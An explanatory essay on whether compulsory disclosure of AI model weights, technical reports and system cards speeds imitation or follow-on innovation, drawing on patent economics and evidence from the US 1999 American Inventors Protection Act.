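# Compulsory technical disclosure and the spread of frontier AI methods

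## Filings, system cards and weight files

Compulsory technical disclosure, or compelled disclosure, is the publication of technical information that a law or regulator requires of a firm. Patents are the familiar case. An inventor describes the invention publicly, in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, in exchange for a temporary monopoly. Regulators of various products also require technical filings and make many of them public. Economists have studied who copies the disclosed technology, who builds on it, and whether firms that must disclose invent less once they know that competitors will read the filings.

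Similar questions now arise about artificial intelligence. A small number of companies develop the most capable general-purpose models, often called "frontier AI", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements. If the law makes AI developers publish more, do rivals catch up faster, does safety knowledge spread, or both? Here, the originator is the firm whose technology becomes public, and a follower is any other firm or person who may use the information. The originator's lead time is the time before followers match it. A disclosure rule might shorten that time a great deal or hardly at all, and much depends on exactly what the developer has to hand over.

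### Weights

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is gibberish. Training adjusts the weights little by little, over trillions of tokens of text, until the predictions are good. Later rounds train the model to answer questions or write software, and the final weights are stored in a file.

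Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, weights), of which 104 billion are used to produce each token, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. The card gives a storage format of about four bits per weight, so the file should be roughly 1.4 terabytes, small enough for a consumer hard disk. The download page for the successor model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has the few lines of code that load and run it. But the compatible machine listed in Dell's copy of the K3 card is a server with Nvidia B300 chips. Such hardware is an example of what economists call complementary assets, the things a follower needs besides the information, such as computing power, data and skilled staff.

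An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, under which the developer must also supply the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and see the whole probability distribution. A user of a closed model enters text and gets text back from a hidden procedure that may involve several models and filters.

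People who have the weight file can study it, change it and pass it on. Bengio and colleagues describe downstream developers adapting open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. People with worse intentions can train away the refusals that the developer built in, and the developer cannot recall the file. Further training on existing weights can also make a model more capable. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training (the training that follows the first, general round), and reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on an in-house test of long coding tasks. Moonshot did this with its own staff, data and training software, which an outsider starting from the same weights would have to find elsewhere.

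A weight file contains no account of how the developer made the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, avoid the term "open source" for models released as weights alone because nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without the training code and data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documents of 27 open-weight releases against 24 criteria on pretraining, the first and general round of training. The average release met 5.19 of them. Of the 27, 23 stated the size of the training data, five adequately explained how the developer had acquired it, and none met the criterion on training code. The absence of training code is partly due to how the audit grouped the models, since it put those with substantial public code and data into a separate group of 14, which averaged 16.07. A release can also fail a criterion despite disclosing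 a good deal of partial information, so a careful reader could probably learn somewhat more than the low average suggests.

### Technical reports

A technical report is a developer's public document on how it built and trained a model. *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on K3, covers the model's architecture, its training and the engineering needed for a model of this size. The abstract gives a combined gain in scaling efficiency (roughly, performance for a given amount of computing) of about 2.5 times over the previous model.

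How much a follower can learn from such a report varies widely. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of six open models, gives the number of pretraining tokens for the smallest one (5.03 trillion), the schedule for lowering its learning rate, and the length and order of the later stages. It also reports that when the developers applied their recipe for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on mathematics to this model, the output lost its variety, a failure that researchers call entropy collapse. They got round the problem by alternating mathematics with coding. Know-how of this kind is usually tacit knowledge, which people hold but do not write down. A follower who reads this account of it may be spared the same failed run.

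*Motif 3* (2026) is much vaguer about data. It reports about 12.5 trillion tokens from a "broad mixture of general, technical, multilingual, and reasoning-oriented sources", which is too little detail for anyone to assemble the same collection. Later reports on a model family can also disclose less than earlier ones. Meta's report on Llama 1 named the data sources and the share of each, but Islam and Zaman found no equivalent breakdown in the later Llama reports they examined.

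A complete report saves a developer trying to reproduce a model some experiments and dead ends, but the developer still has to rent the computers, gather the text and hire people who can complete a large training run. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### System cards

A system card is a developer's public document on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. It is called a "system" card because users seldom use a model on its own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

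The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, consists of test results and judgements about risk. Anthropic treats the model as capable of helping with known types of chemical and biological weapon, though not with novel ones, and considers it far from able to replace the company's own researchers. When tested as an agent acting on a computer, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Training takes up little room in cards of this kind. According to the section list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for those models begins with a single summary of training, followed by chapters on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards and agents.

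Other companies make different choices about what to disclose. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of documentation from five developers, found that Google's document for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data and architecture, while OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including attacks by several outside testing organisations. A law that required only "a system card" could therefore get quite different information from different firms.

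A customer can use a system card to decide whether a model suits a task, and a safety researcher can repeat one of the tests or borrow a safeguard. A rival learns what level of performance is possible. That has some value because it removes doubt about whether a line of work can succeed, but a benchmark score doesn't show how to achieve it.

### Documents and working material

Patents and regulatory filings resemble system cards and technical reports in that the reader gets a text and has to turn it into something that works, and may fail. Weight files are more like the cell lines and specially bred mice that life sciences laboratories share with one another. A laboratory that receives such a mouse can experiment on it without knowing how to produce one.

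Neither comparison is exact. A patent holder can sue a firm that copies the invention during the patent's term, but the publisher of a system card has no such right over the facts in it, so followers may use AI documents more freely than patents. However, a patent must explain how to make the invention, which a system card need not do. Somebody has to breed and ship a mouse, while anyone with a weight file can copy it for almost nothing and send it to a stranger. Developers do attach licences to their weights, as Moonshot did with K3, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms restrain anyone for long. They cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

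Material such as weight files also lets outsiders check a document's claims. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 with benchmark results and a promise to release the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, warned that nobody outside the company could verify the figures until then. This slightly overstates the problem, since the model was already available through Moonshot's programming interface and anyone could have run the public tests there. But the company controls the interface, and users can't inspect the model's internals through it. The weights were on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

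Some copying requires neither documents nor the weight file. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which only requires querying the stronger model and keeping its answers. Staff who change employers also take knowledge with them. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months, but no one can tell from the size of that gap which of these routes their developers took. If they mostly distil, making publication rules stricter or looser would have little effect.

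### Copying, building further, and who decides to publish

Imitation is reproducing what the originator already does, while follow-on innovation is new work that builds on the disclosed technology. A baker who works out how a competitor makes a rye loaf and sells the same loaf is imitating. If she uses what she learned to develop a gluten-free loaf that nobody sold before, that is follow-on innovation. With an open-weight model, a company that only hosts K3 and charges for access is imitating Moonshot's service, while a group that adapts K3 to a language the model handled badly is doing follow-on innovation.

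The distinction between imitation and follow-on work matters because imitation reduces the originator's reward, and perhaps the incentive to invent, while follow-on work creates something new. Safety complicates this because a lawmaker who wanted safety knowledge to spread would welcome some imitation. For example, a developer might copy a competitor's test for dangerous biological knowledge question by question, which is strictly imitation but spreads that knowledge.

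Disclosure can be compelled or voluntary, and the release of model weights has so far been voluntary. Companies choose whether to keep their weights private, allow limited access or let anyone download them. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for this choice, so one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Open-weight releases have been voluntary, so they are only indirect evidence of what compulsory disclosure would do. A company is presumably most willing to release its weights when it gains from wide use and has little to lose from copying, for instance because it is behind and wants customers. A legal duty would change the behaviour of the other companies, which have the most to protect.

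The same difficulty leads economists to look for natural experiments, studies that use a change outside the researchers' control, such as a new law, to estimate cause and effect. Simply comparing firms that publish with firms that do not would mix the effect of publishing with whatever led those firms to publish. Economists usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose a law makes pump manufacturers publish their test data but does not apply to fan manufacturers. After the law, the average time competitors need to match a new pump falls from 20 months to 12, and the average time to match a new fan falls from 24 months to 21. The time for fans fell by 3 months without any law, perhaps because design software improved for everyone, so the estimated effect of the law is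 8 − 3 = 5 months. This assumes that the time for pumps would also have fallen by 3 months without the law. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the times for pumps and fans changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If fan makers learn from the pump data, part of their 3-month reduction is also an effect of the law, and the 5-month estimate is too low. This would be a serious problem in studying AI, because a system card on a website reaches developers in every country on the same day, and firms unaffected by the disclosure may be hard to find.

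## What economic theory says about compelled disclosure

Suppose an engineer offers a glass manufacturer a way to halve the fuel its furnace burns. The manufacturer wants to know how the method works before paying, but once the engineer explains it, the manufacturer has it for free. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a fundamental paradox in the demand for information. A cautious buyer might offer the average value of past methods, which is too little for an excellent method and too much for a poor one. Even if the engineer makes a sale, the first customer can copy the method for almost nothing and resell it.

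Once a glassmaking method exists, it would be best to let every glassmaker use it free, because explaining it costs so little. But then nobody would pay for further furnace research. Arrow concluded that private firms do too little research, and that when a firm charges for a result, too few people use it. He expected the shortage to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly to other researchers. A firm can profit from such results only by keeping them from its rivals, which hampers the rivals' own research. His remedy was for governments and other nonprofit bodies to pay for research, and he did not propose making private firms publish theirs.

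Companies that sell access to an AI model over the internet partly avoid the buyer's paradox, because a customer can try the model on real work for a few dollars and judge its value without seeing the weights. But Arrow also argued that using information productively is "bound to reveal it, at least in part". Distillation is an example, because a competitor can use the answers that customers pay for as training data.

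### The patent bargain

An engineer who patents a furnace method can safely explain it to anyone, because the patent lets the engineer sue a glassmaker who uses it without a licence. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) quotes a 1974 Supreme Court opinion that describes seventeen years of exclusive use as the "high price" the government pays for disclosure.

Anyone may use a patented method after the patent expires. Fromer (2009) notes in *Patent Disclosure* that competitors can also read the patent and design around it. Gallini (2002) argues that disclosure can justify patents even where they don't encourage invention, but that strong patents may discourage later inventors who need to build on the first invention.

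A law that requires system cards gives the developer no exclusivity in return. When Congress made patent applications public earlier, it let applicants claim royalties for use between publication and grant. Patenting is also optional, since an inventor can keep the invention secret instead, while a developer can avoid publishing a system card only by not releasing the model, or perhaps by leaving the jurisdiction. The developer therefore has more reason than a patent applicant to write as little as possible, so patent theory is a better guide to what readers do with disclosed information than to how the developer will behave.

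Even patent holders often write obscurely. Ponce thinks this is probably because competitors could use a clear patent to invent something better that does not infringe. A larger reward does not always bring earlier disclosure. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model of a patent race, firms can wait before filing, and stronger patents make them file later if the extra protection adds more to the value of waiting than to the value of the patent. An AI developer whose card is due on the day of release can similarly delay disclosure by using the model internally before releasing it.

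### How much a firm chooses to reveal

Inventions often come in steps, and an early step may be worth more to a competitor than to customers. Scotchmer and Green (1990), in *Novelty and Disclosure in Patent Law*, studied how new an invention should have to be to qualify for a patent. If small steps qualify, a firm that is halfway to a better battery can patent its progress so far, and a competitor who reads the patent can build on that work. If only large steps qualify, both firms may work in secret until one finishes the battery, and the other may have repeated most of its experiments. The rule also affects how much each firm expects to earn from research, and so whether it starts at all.

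*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) points out that a firm in Scotchmer and Green's model either suppresses its invention or patents it and reveals everything. In practice, inventors can patent one part of a process and keep the settings that make it work secret.

In Anton and Yao's model, two firms make the same product, and one of them, the innovator, has privately discovered a cheaper way to make it. The innovator decides whether to patent the method and how much of it to explain. A fuller explanation lets the competitor produce more cheaply. The competitor infers from the explanation how good the whole invention is, then either copies what it has read or keeps its old method. If the innovator has a patent, a competitor that copies risks having to pay damages. Both firms then choose how much to produce. The innovator has a reason to explain something because a competitor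 that believes it faces a very efficient firm will produce less. The explanation is credible because only a firm that has cut its costs can teach others to do the same.

The table gives the model's predictions for one set of values, in which nobody buys the product at a price of 100 or more, the old method costs 60 a unit, and a firm that copies a patented method expects to pay a tenth of its revenue in damages. Where the model has several solutions, the table uses the one that is best for the innovator.

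| Innovator's new cost per unit | Takes a patent? | Competitor's cost per unit if it copies | Share of the cost saving revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Yes | 55 | 100% |
| 45 | Yes | 49.8 | 68% |
| 34 | No | 53.3 | 26% |
| 10 | No | 41.3 | 37% |

When the improvement is small, the competitor prefers keeping its old method to risking damages, so the innovator can safely disclose everything. A medium-sized improvement is worth copying, so the innovator withholds part of it and collects the expected damages as a kind of royalty. When the improvement is large and the patent is weak (in Anton, Greene and Yao's sense, likely to fail in court or easy to get around), the royalty matters less than staying well ahead, so the innovator gives up the patent and relies mostly on secrecy. The innovator discloses a smaller share of a large improvement than of a small one, but the competitor still learns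 more from the large one. The innovator in the last row reveals 18.7 of its saving of 50, while the one in the first row reveals all of its saving of 5.

Ford may have behaved this way. Between 1913 and 1915, it let journalists write at length about its new moving assembly line, whose processes it had not patented. One series of articles became a 440-page book, but readers still got only part of the knowledge needed to make the system work. Anton and Yao suggest that Ford wanted competitors to see how low its costs were and be reluctant to challenge it.

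In Anton and Yao's model, if expected damages fall towards zero, as they would for a system card, the range of improvements that the innovator explains in full shrinks to nothing. However, the competitor in the model can immediately use whatever it reads, without extra skill or equipment, which makes disclosure look more dangerous to the innovator than it often is.

Investors also read disclosures. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model concerns a manager who knows how well a company is doing and decides whether to tell investors. Investors suspect bad news when a manager stays silent, so if disclosure were free, every manager with anything better than the worst possible news would disclose it. A cost of disclosure gives managers another reason to stay silent, so investors no longer assume the worst. Often the cost comes from revealing information that helps competitors. This information is "proprietary",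 which *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* defines as information whose release could change the firm's future earnings.

Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, restates Verrecchia's main result that the higher the cost of disclosure, the better the news must be before a manager discloses it. If companies are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs 10, the manager of a company worth 20 is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Disclosure would leave the company worth 10, and investors would also value it at 10 if it stayed silent, because silent companies are worth between 0 and 20, an average of 10. If the cost rises to 20, the threshold for disclosure rises to 40.

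In Verrecchia's model, companies disclose their best news, while in Anton and Yao's they keep their biggest advances mostly hidden. The models differ because Verrecchia assumes that disclosure costs every company the same amount, whereas Anton and Yao assume that a bigger advance gives the competitor more to copy. An AI developer faces both situations. It would publish a high benchmark score without being required to, because the score impresses investors and customers and teaches competitors little. The training method behind the score could teach competitors a great deal, so the developer has a reason to keep it secret. A disclosure law will therefore change behaviour most if it requires developers to disclose training methods, or bad news such as a failed safety test.

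Firms also have little reason to publish failed research. *Rewarding Failure* points out that publishing it could help other firms avoid the same dead ends, but the firm that publishes can't easily profit from doing so. *K2-Horizon* is an exception because it voluntarily describes reinforcement learning that went wrong.

### What a reader needs

A technical document is of little use to a firm that cannot understand it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the title term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had already learned another language, Pascal. Firms acquire much of this background knowledge through their own research,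 so research gives them both new results and the ability to use other people's.

Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can simply hire the ability to use outside knowledge. New staff take time to learn how the firm works, and much of that knowledge is tacit. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to recognize what it is missing, which they call lockout. A compulsory report on training a frontier model would therefore most help the few companies that already train such models, which are the originator's closest rivals.

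Absorptive capacity also complicates the usual prediction that firms spend less on research when rivals can use their results. If anyone could use a rival's results without effort, each firm would be tempted to wait and copy. But if a firm must do its own research to use them, its research department becomes more valuable when rivals publish more. Cohen and Levinthal's *Innovation and Learning* (1989) showed that leaks of knowledge between rivals can therefore increase an industry's total research. Jaravel and Aghion (2015), in *Knowledge spillovers, innovation and growth*, apply the same idea to whole economies, for instance to explain why some countries catch up with others and some fall further behind.

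A follower may understand a document perfectly and still be unable to act on it. In 1986 the economist David Teece argued that inventors often lose out to imitators because the imitators often have better complementary assets, such as factories, sales networks and service staff. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s and left the business within about a decade, while General Electric, which had long sold and serviced hospital equipment, did well.

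In AI, computing power is often the scarce asset. A university group that reads a complete training report lacks the computing power to act on it, so the developer loses little by sharing it with them. A large cloud company with spare chips might benefit more from the report than the start-up that wrote it.

### When disclosure stops a project

A firm has a possible research project that would cost 100. Being ahead of its rivals would earn the firm 20 a month, and without disclosure it expects to stay ahead for eight months. It would earn 160, a profit of 60, so it invests. If a law makes the firm publish its methods, and rivals would then catch up after four months, earnings would fall to 80. The project would lose 20, so the firm drops it. But if the rivals have to publish too, and reading their documents would save the firm 30 in experiments, the project would cost only 70. The firm would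 then make a profit of 10, so it invests.

| | Firm learns nothing from rivals (cost 100) | Firm learns from rivals' documents (cost 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals do not read the firm's methods (eight-month lead) | Profit of 60 | Profit of 90 |
| Rivals read the firm's methods (four-month lead) | Loss of 20 | Profit of 10 |

Whether the law encourages or discourages research therefore depends on who learns from whose disclosures. A company the law doesn't cover can read its rivals' disclosures without publishing its own, and makes 90. If the law covers a company but none of its rivals, the company publishes and learns nothing in return, and loses 20. A clear leader may also lose even when the law covers everybody, because it has little to learn from its rivals.

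When everyone reads everyone else's disclosures, the project is still worthwhile, but a more expensive one might not be. Without disclosure, a project that costs 130 and earns 160 is worthwhile. With disclosure, the same 30% saving would reduce its cost to 91, but it would earn only 80. For every previously worthwhile project to remain so, research costs have to fall by at least the same percentage as the lead, in this case by half. The saving would also shrink if rivals cancelled projects of their own, since they would have less to publish. Hegde and colleagues' framework for patents has the same two opposing forces, cheaper invention and free-riding, and also leaves the net effect open.

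Disclosure might also push a leader to work harder. Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention replaces profits that the monopolist already earns. He did not apply this to disclosure, but it can be extended. Suppose the firm in the example would keep earning 12 a month from its present model if it did nothing. A new model that earns 20 a month then adds only 8, or 64 over eight months, so the firm does not spend 100 to get it. If disclosure has already let rivals compete away the 12, the new model adds the full 20, or 80 over four months, which justifies the reduced cost of 70. Short leads have not stopped invention elsewhere. Bessen and Maskin observe that software, computers and semiconductors were among the most innovative industries for decades, despite weak patents and rapid imitation.

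Some documents help rivals without shortening the developer's lead. If a developer publishes its test for dangerous biological knowledge, other developers save the cost of designing one, but customers have no new reason to switch. Disclosing a safeguard that customers will pay for, such as good resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a web page, is more likely to shorten the lead.

The numbers in these examples are invented. To replace them with real ones, researchers would need to measure what imitation still costs a follower who has the document, including chips and staff. They would also need to measure how many months of lead the originator loses because of the document, beyond what it would lose anyway to departing employees and distillation. The saving of 30 represents duplicated research that the firm avoids, which is hard to observe because the experiments were never run. Cancelling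 a project is the most drastic way an originator might respond to the law. It could also describe its methods vaguely, delay a release, or move its research towards things the law does not cover.

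## Evidence from the publication of patents

Until late 2000, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. If the office refused the application or the inventor withdrew it, the public never saw it. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 requires the office to publish applications after 18 months, even if it has not reached a decision. The rule covers applications filed from 29 November 2000. Inventors kept broadly the same exclusive rights, so economists could study the effects of publishing technical information sooner.

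The European Patent Office had published patent applications at 18 months since 1977, and the United States agreed to do the same after trade negotiations in 1994. Supporters in Congress argued that American researchers were repeating work because they could not see foreign competitors' applications. Opponents included 26 Nobel laureates, who wrote to the Senate that the Act would "discourage the flow of new inventions" by weakening the protection of small inventors relative to large multinationals (quoted in Valentine, 2019, *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*).

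US applicants may opt out of early publication if they give up foreign patents. Opting out can keep an invention secret for years, since half of the US applications filed in 2005 took more than 38 months to become patents. Hegde and colleagues report that only 8.6% of successful applicants opted out between 2000 and 2003. The share ranged from almost none in the making of metal chains to about a quarter in one class of electrical circuits. The low average suggests that most inventors did not mind publication very much, although those who wanted a European patent could not opt out, and the European office would have published their applications anyway.

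Johnson and Popp's *Forced Out of the Closet* (2003) used patents from 1976 to 1996 to predict the Act's effects before they were visible. Major inventions take longer to examine, so they had stayed secret the longest and would be the most affected. Johnson and Popp expected knowledge to spread faster, but their simulation showed only a small short-run benefit and no lasting one.

### One invention in two patent offices

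Hegde and colleagues model an inventor's decision about whether to pursue a patent, to show why publishing applications could either increase or reduce invention. Suppose the patent would be worth 24, developing it costs 10, and there is a 20% chance that somebody else has already filed the same idea. An inventor who comes second, or who never tries, can still earn 12 by selling ordinary products. If applications are secret, the inventor has to spend the 10 before finding out whether somebody else has filed, and can expect 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 12 − 10 = 11.6. That is less than 12, so the inventor drops the idea. If applications are public, the inventor checks first and spends the 10 only if nobody else has filed. The expected return is then 0.8 × (24 − 10) + 0.2 × 12 = 13.6, which is more than 12, so the inventor goes ahead.

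But published applications may also help firms that do not invent. If everyone can borrow from what others disclose, and ordinary products now earn 15 while a successful patent leaves only 14 after costs, the patent is no longer worth pursuing. Hegde and colleagues therefore expected more citations and fewer duplicates, but thought total patenting might rise, fall or stay the same.

To measure the effect, they matched 316,563 US patents filed between 1998 and 2003 to applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office. An unusually good invention should attract attention in both places, so comparing these "twins" removes differences in quality. The European office published applications after 18 months throughout the period, while the US office began publishing much sooner once the Act took effect. The estimated effect is the change in the gap in attention between the twins.

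The 2022 working paper estimated the average acceleration at about two years. The final version, which Hegde and colleagues published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2023, puts it at about 1.5 years and also finds that citations increased and came sooner. The table gives the working paper's estimates.

| Outcome for US patents, compared with their European twins | Change after the Act |
|---|---|
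| Citations in the three years after publication | Fewer |
| Citations in the five years after publication | +5.7% |
| Citations in the ten years after publication | +14.7% |
| Time from application to the first, third, fifth and seventh citation | −25% to −29% |
| Overlap with a moderately similar later patent (50th percentile) | +12.0% |
| Overlap with one of the most similar later patents (95th percentile) | −2.1% |

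Hegde and colleagues measured the overlap between patents by comparing the technical categories that the patent office assigns to them. If one patent falls half under lamps and half under glassmaking, and another falls wholly under lamps, they score about 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers compared each patent with other firms' patents in the same field, filed 19 to 36 months later. After the Act, moderately similar patents became more similar and the most similar ones became less similar. We would expect this if inventors borrowed more from neighbouring work while avoiding ideas that others had already claimed. The evidence for avoidance is weaker, because the most similar patents did not become less similar when the researchers compared wording instead of categories.

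The Act affected these inventions even though anybody could already read the European twin after 18 months. Hegde and colleagues argue that this is because inventors search foreign patent offices less thoroughly than their own. To check, they repeated the analysis with twins at the Japanese office, which publishes in Japanese. The time to a first citation fell by 37%, against 20% in the comparable European analysis. For inventions filed under an international treaty, which already appeared in a single searchable collection, the Act barely changed the number of citations.

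So a document can be public for years without reaching the people who could use it. As the authors point out, the twin estimates are probably too low for an invention that would otherwise have been completely secret. They may also not apply well to AI documents, because a system card on a well-known company's website is much easier to find than a foreign patent application.

### What a citation records

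A patent cites earlier patents to show what was already known, so that the patent office can judge what is new. The inventor may have learned from a cited patent, or a lawyer or examiner may have found it after the inventor finished the work.

The dates suggest that references are often added during examination. Before the Act, the first application to cite a patent came, on average, 30 to 33 months after the patent's own application, about as long as the average patent in the twin sample waited for its grant. Many of the citing inventors had therefore probably filed before they could have read the earlier patent.

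The 25 to 29% fall in delay also partly reflects the earlier publication that the Act required. Hegde and colleagues count from the day of application, so the measured delay would fall even if every reader took exactly as long as before to respond to a published document.

The citation counts avoid this problem because they start on the day of publication. But patents attract extra citations when the office grants them, and before the Act the count began on that day. The authors think this biases short-period comparisons downward, which would explain the fall in the first three years. The ten-year figure is less affected.

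Hegde and colleagues ran several checks on the rise in citations. Citations to the European twins did not fall, which suggests that later inventors had not just switched to citing the American twins. Self-citations showed no consistent rise, and the Act should have had little effect on them because firms already know their own inventions. Citations also did not rise for patents that the office granted within 18 months, which the Act did not affect. These checks make it unlikely that the rise is a coincidence, but they cannot show whether the inventors learned more or their lawyers just had more documents to search.

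Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, compared patents filed just before and just after the start date, which should otherwise be similar (a regression discontinuity design). Publishing a patent one year earlier raised its citations by 12%.

Baruffaldi and Simeth also found that the additional citations mostly did not come from further away, and that slightly more of them came from closely related technologies. The increase was about twice as large in patents filed by specialist firms of patent attorneys, which are skilled at searching the patent literature. They conclude that earlier disclosure mainly reaches people who are already looking and can understand what they find, much as Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would predict. But citations may also have risen simply because attorneys cite what their searches turn up, and the Act gave them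 more to find.

Patent citations also miss firms that use a published idea but never apply for a patent. In AI, follow-on work often appears as a new model or a research paper, so patent citations would miss a great deal of it.

### Duplicates, licences and shareholders

When an examiner decides that a claim in a patent application is obvious or not new, the patent office sends the applicant a refusal naming the earlier patent that led to the decision. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2019) counted these refusals in *Early disclosure law reduces duplication in the US and European patent systems*. A refusal points to repetition, whereas an ordinary citation could come from an inventor who built on the earlier patent or from one who unknowingly repeated it.

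They found that the Act reduced duplicated claims by between 2.9 and 14.3%. The US records of refusals began only in March 2008, more than seven years after the Act took effect, so many early refusals are missing. European examiners' reports go back to 1977 and gave consistent results. Still, a firm that reads a competitor's application early might abandon its own project and save the money, or it might finish the project and word its claims to avoid a refusal. Both responses would reduce the count of duplicated claims, but only abandoning the project would prevent wasted research.

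Publication can also help the originator find customers. Hegde and Luo's *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (2018) studied licensing in the biomedical industry, where a small company often sells the right to use its invention to a larger one. After the Act, these deals happened about 10 months sooner on average, and many followed shortly after the 18-month publication. This fits Arrow's point that a buyer cannot judge an idea without seeing it. A drug company can read the published application before paying, and the pending patent makes it safer for the inventor to reveal the invention.

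Kadowaki and Nagaoka (2024) point out in *Early Disclosure and Patent Value* that early publication also benefits the originator by establishing sooner who came first. An AI developer that publishes an unpatented training method may gain a reputation for it but cannot charge other developers for using it.

Investors also respond to publication. IESE's *When patent disclosure attracts the wrong crowd* (2026), a business school's summary of work by Blanco, García and Wehrheim, covers 1,916 firms between 1999 and 2002. The firms most affected by the Act attracted more short-term investors before their applications became public, while long-term investors did not change their holdings. Many of these short-term investors planned to sell after publication. IESE presents this as an unintended drawback, because firms doing long research projects usually want patient shareholders.

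Blanco, García and Wehrheim were more favourable in an earlier draft, *Mandated disclosure, institutional investors and stock price informativeness* (2021). They found that institutions such as investment funds bought more shares in affected firms and that share prices came to carry more information about each firm. They took this as a sign that managers had become easier to monitor. Both versions concern ownership and trading, so neither can show whether the new shareholders made firms do more or less research.

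### Secrecy orders and patent libraries

Governments sometimes forbid publication instead of requiring it. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered secrecy for more than 11,000 applications, and it lifted the orders together when the war ended. Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these orders to study the effects of keeping inventions secret. Firms that received many orders moved their patenting into other technologies, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some temporarily stopped patenting. Gross also found that later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had been secret for a long time.

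The orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also withheld the patent and stopped the firm from selling the invention. A firm might well leave a field where it could not sell anything, even if it had no objection to secrecy, so the shift in patenting is weak evidence of how much firms value disclosure. The fall in citations is better evidence that secrecy slows followers, though the ban on sales may also have contributed to it. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2023), in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, also use secrecy orders to study follow-on invention, in their case orders under the Invention Secrecy Act.

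Evidence from patent libraries comes closer to isolating the effect of information. Between 1975 and 1997, these libraries were the only places outside the patent office's headquarters where the public could find complete patent documents and the tools to search them, and the office expanded the network over this period. In an article for the Cato Institute, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger point out that a patent applied equally across the country, so when a town gained a library, its inventors could read more patents but had no more freedom to copy them than inventors elsewhere.

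Patenting, citations and the number of jobs all increased near the new libraries. Legal rights had not changed, so the likely cause is easier access to the documents. The result also shows how much it could matter that people otherwise had to travel to the patent office's headquarters to read them. AI documents are free online, so the remaining obstacles are more likely to be skill and computing power than distance.

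### Who did more research, and who did less

Before the Act, the wait for a patent was much longer in some fields than in others. It averaged about 48 months in digital communications and 19 months in the category for artificial flowers, wigs and masks. Publication at 18 months was therefore a large change for a communications company and a very small one for a wig maker. Hegde and colleagues used such differences to estimate the Act's effect on research spending by listed companies. A company in fields where the wait had been one standard deviation longer (about 16 months) increased its research spending by about 4% after the Act. They compare this to raising the US tax credit for research from 20% to 26%. The 4% figure is the same in the 2023 version.

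The increase was largest in fields where new inventions quickly build on old ones. Companies in these fields could also read their competitors' applications sooner, so the result may be encouraging for AI only if AI companies have something to learn from one another's documents.

Valentine reached the opposite conclusion in a dissertation comparing firms whose inventions had usually stayed secret for more than 18 months with firms whose inventions had usually come out by then. In the five years after the Act, compared with the five years before, the first group cut its research intensity (research spending relative to a firm's size) by 10 to 13%. Only firms outside the largest quarter cut back, and smaller firms also lost market share to the largest ones.

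The two studies define being affected by the Act differently. Hegde and colleagues' measure is high for a company in a slow field, where its own and its competitors' applications came out sooner. Valentine's measure is whether the firm itself had been keeping secrets, which captures what it stood to lose but not how much it could now read. A firm that had always published abroad at 18 months lost nothing under the Act but could now read its rivals' US applications sooner. It would be in Valentine's comparison group, where any increase in its research would make the firms that had kept secrets look worse by comparison.

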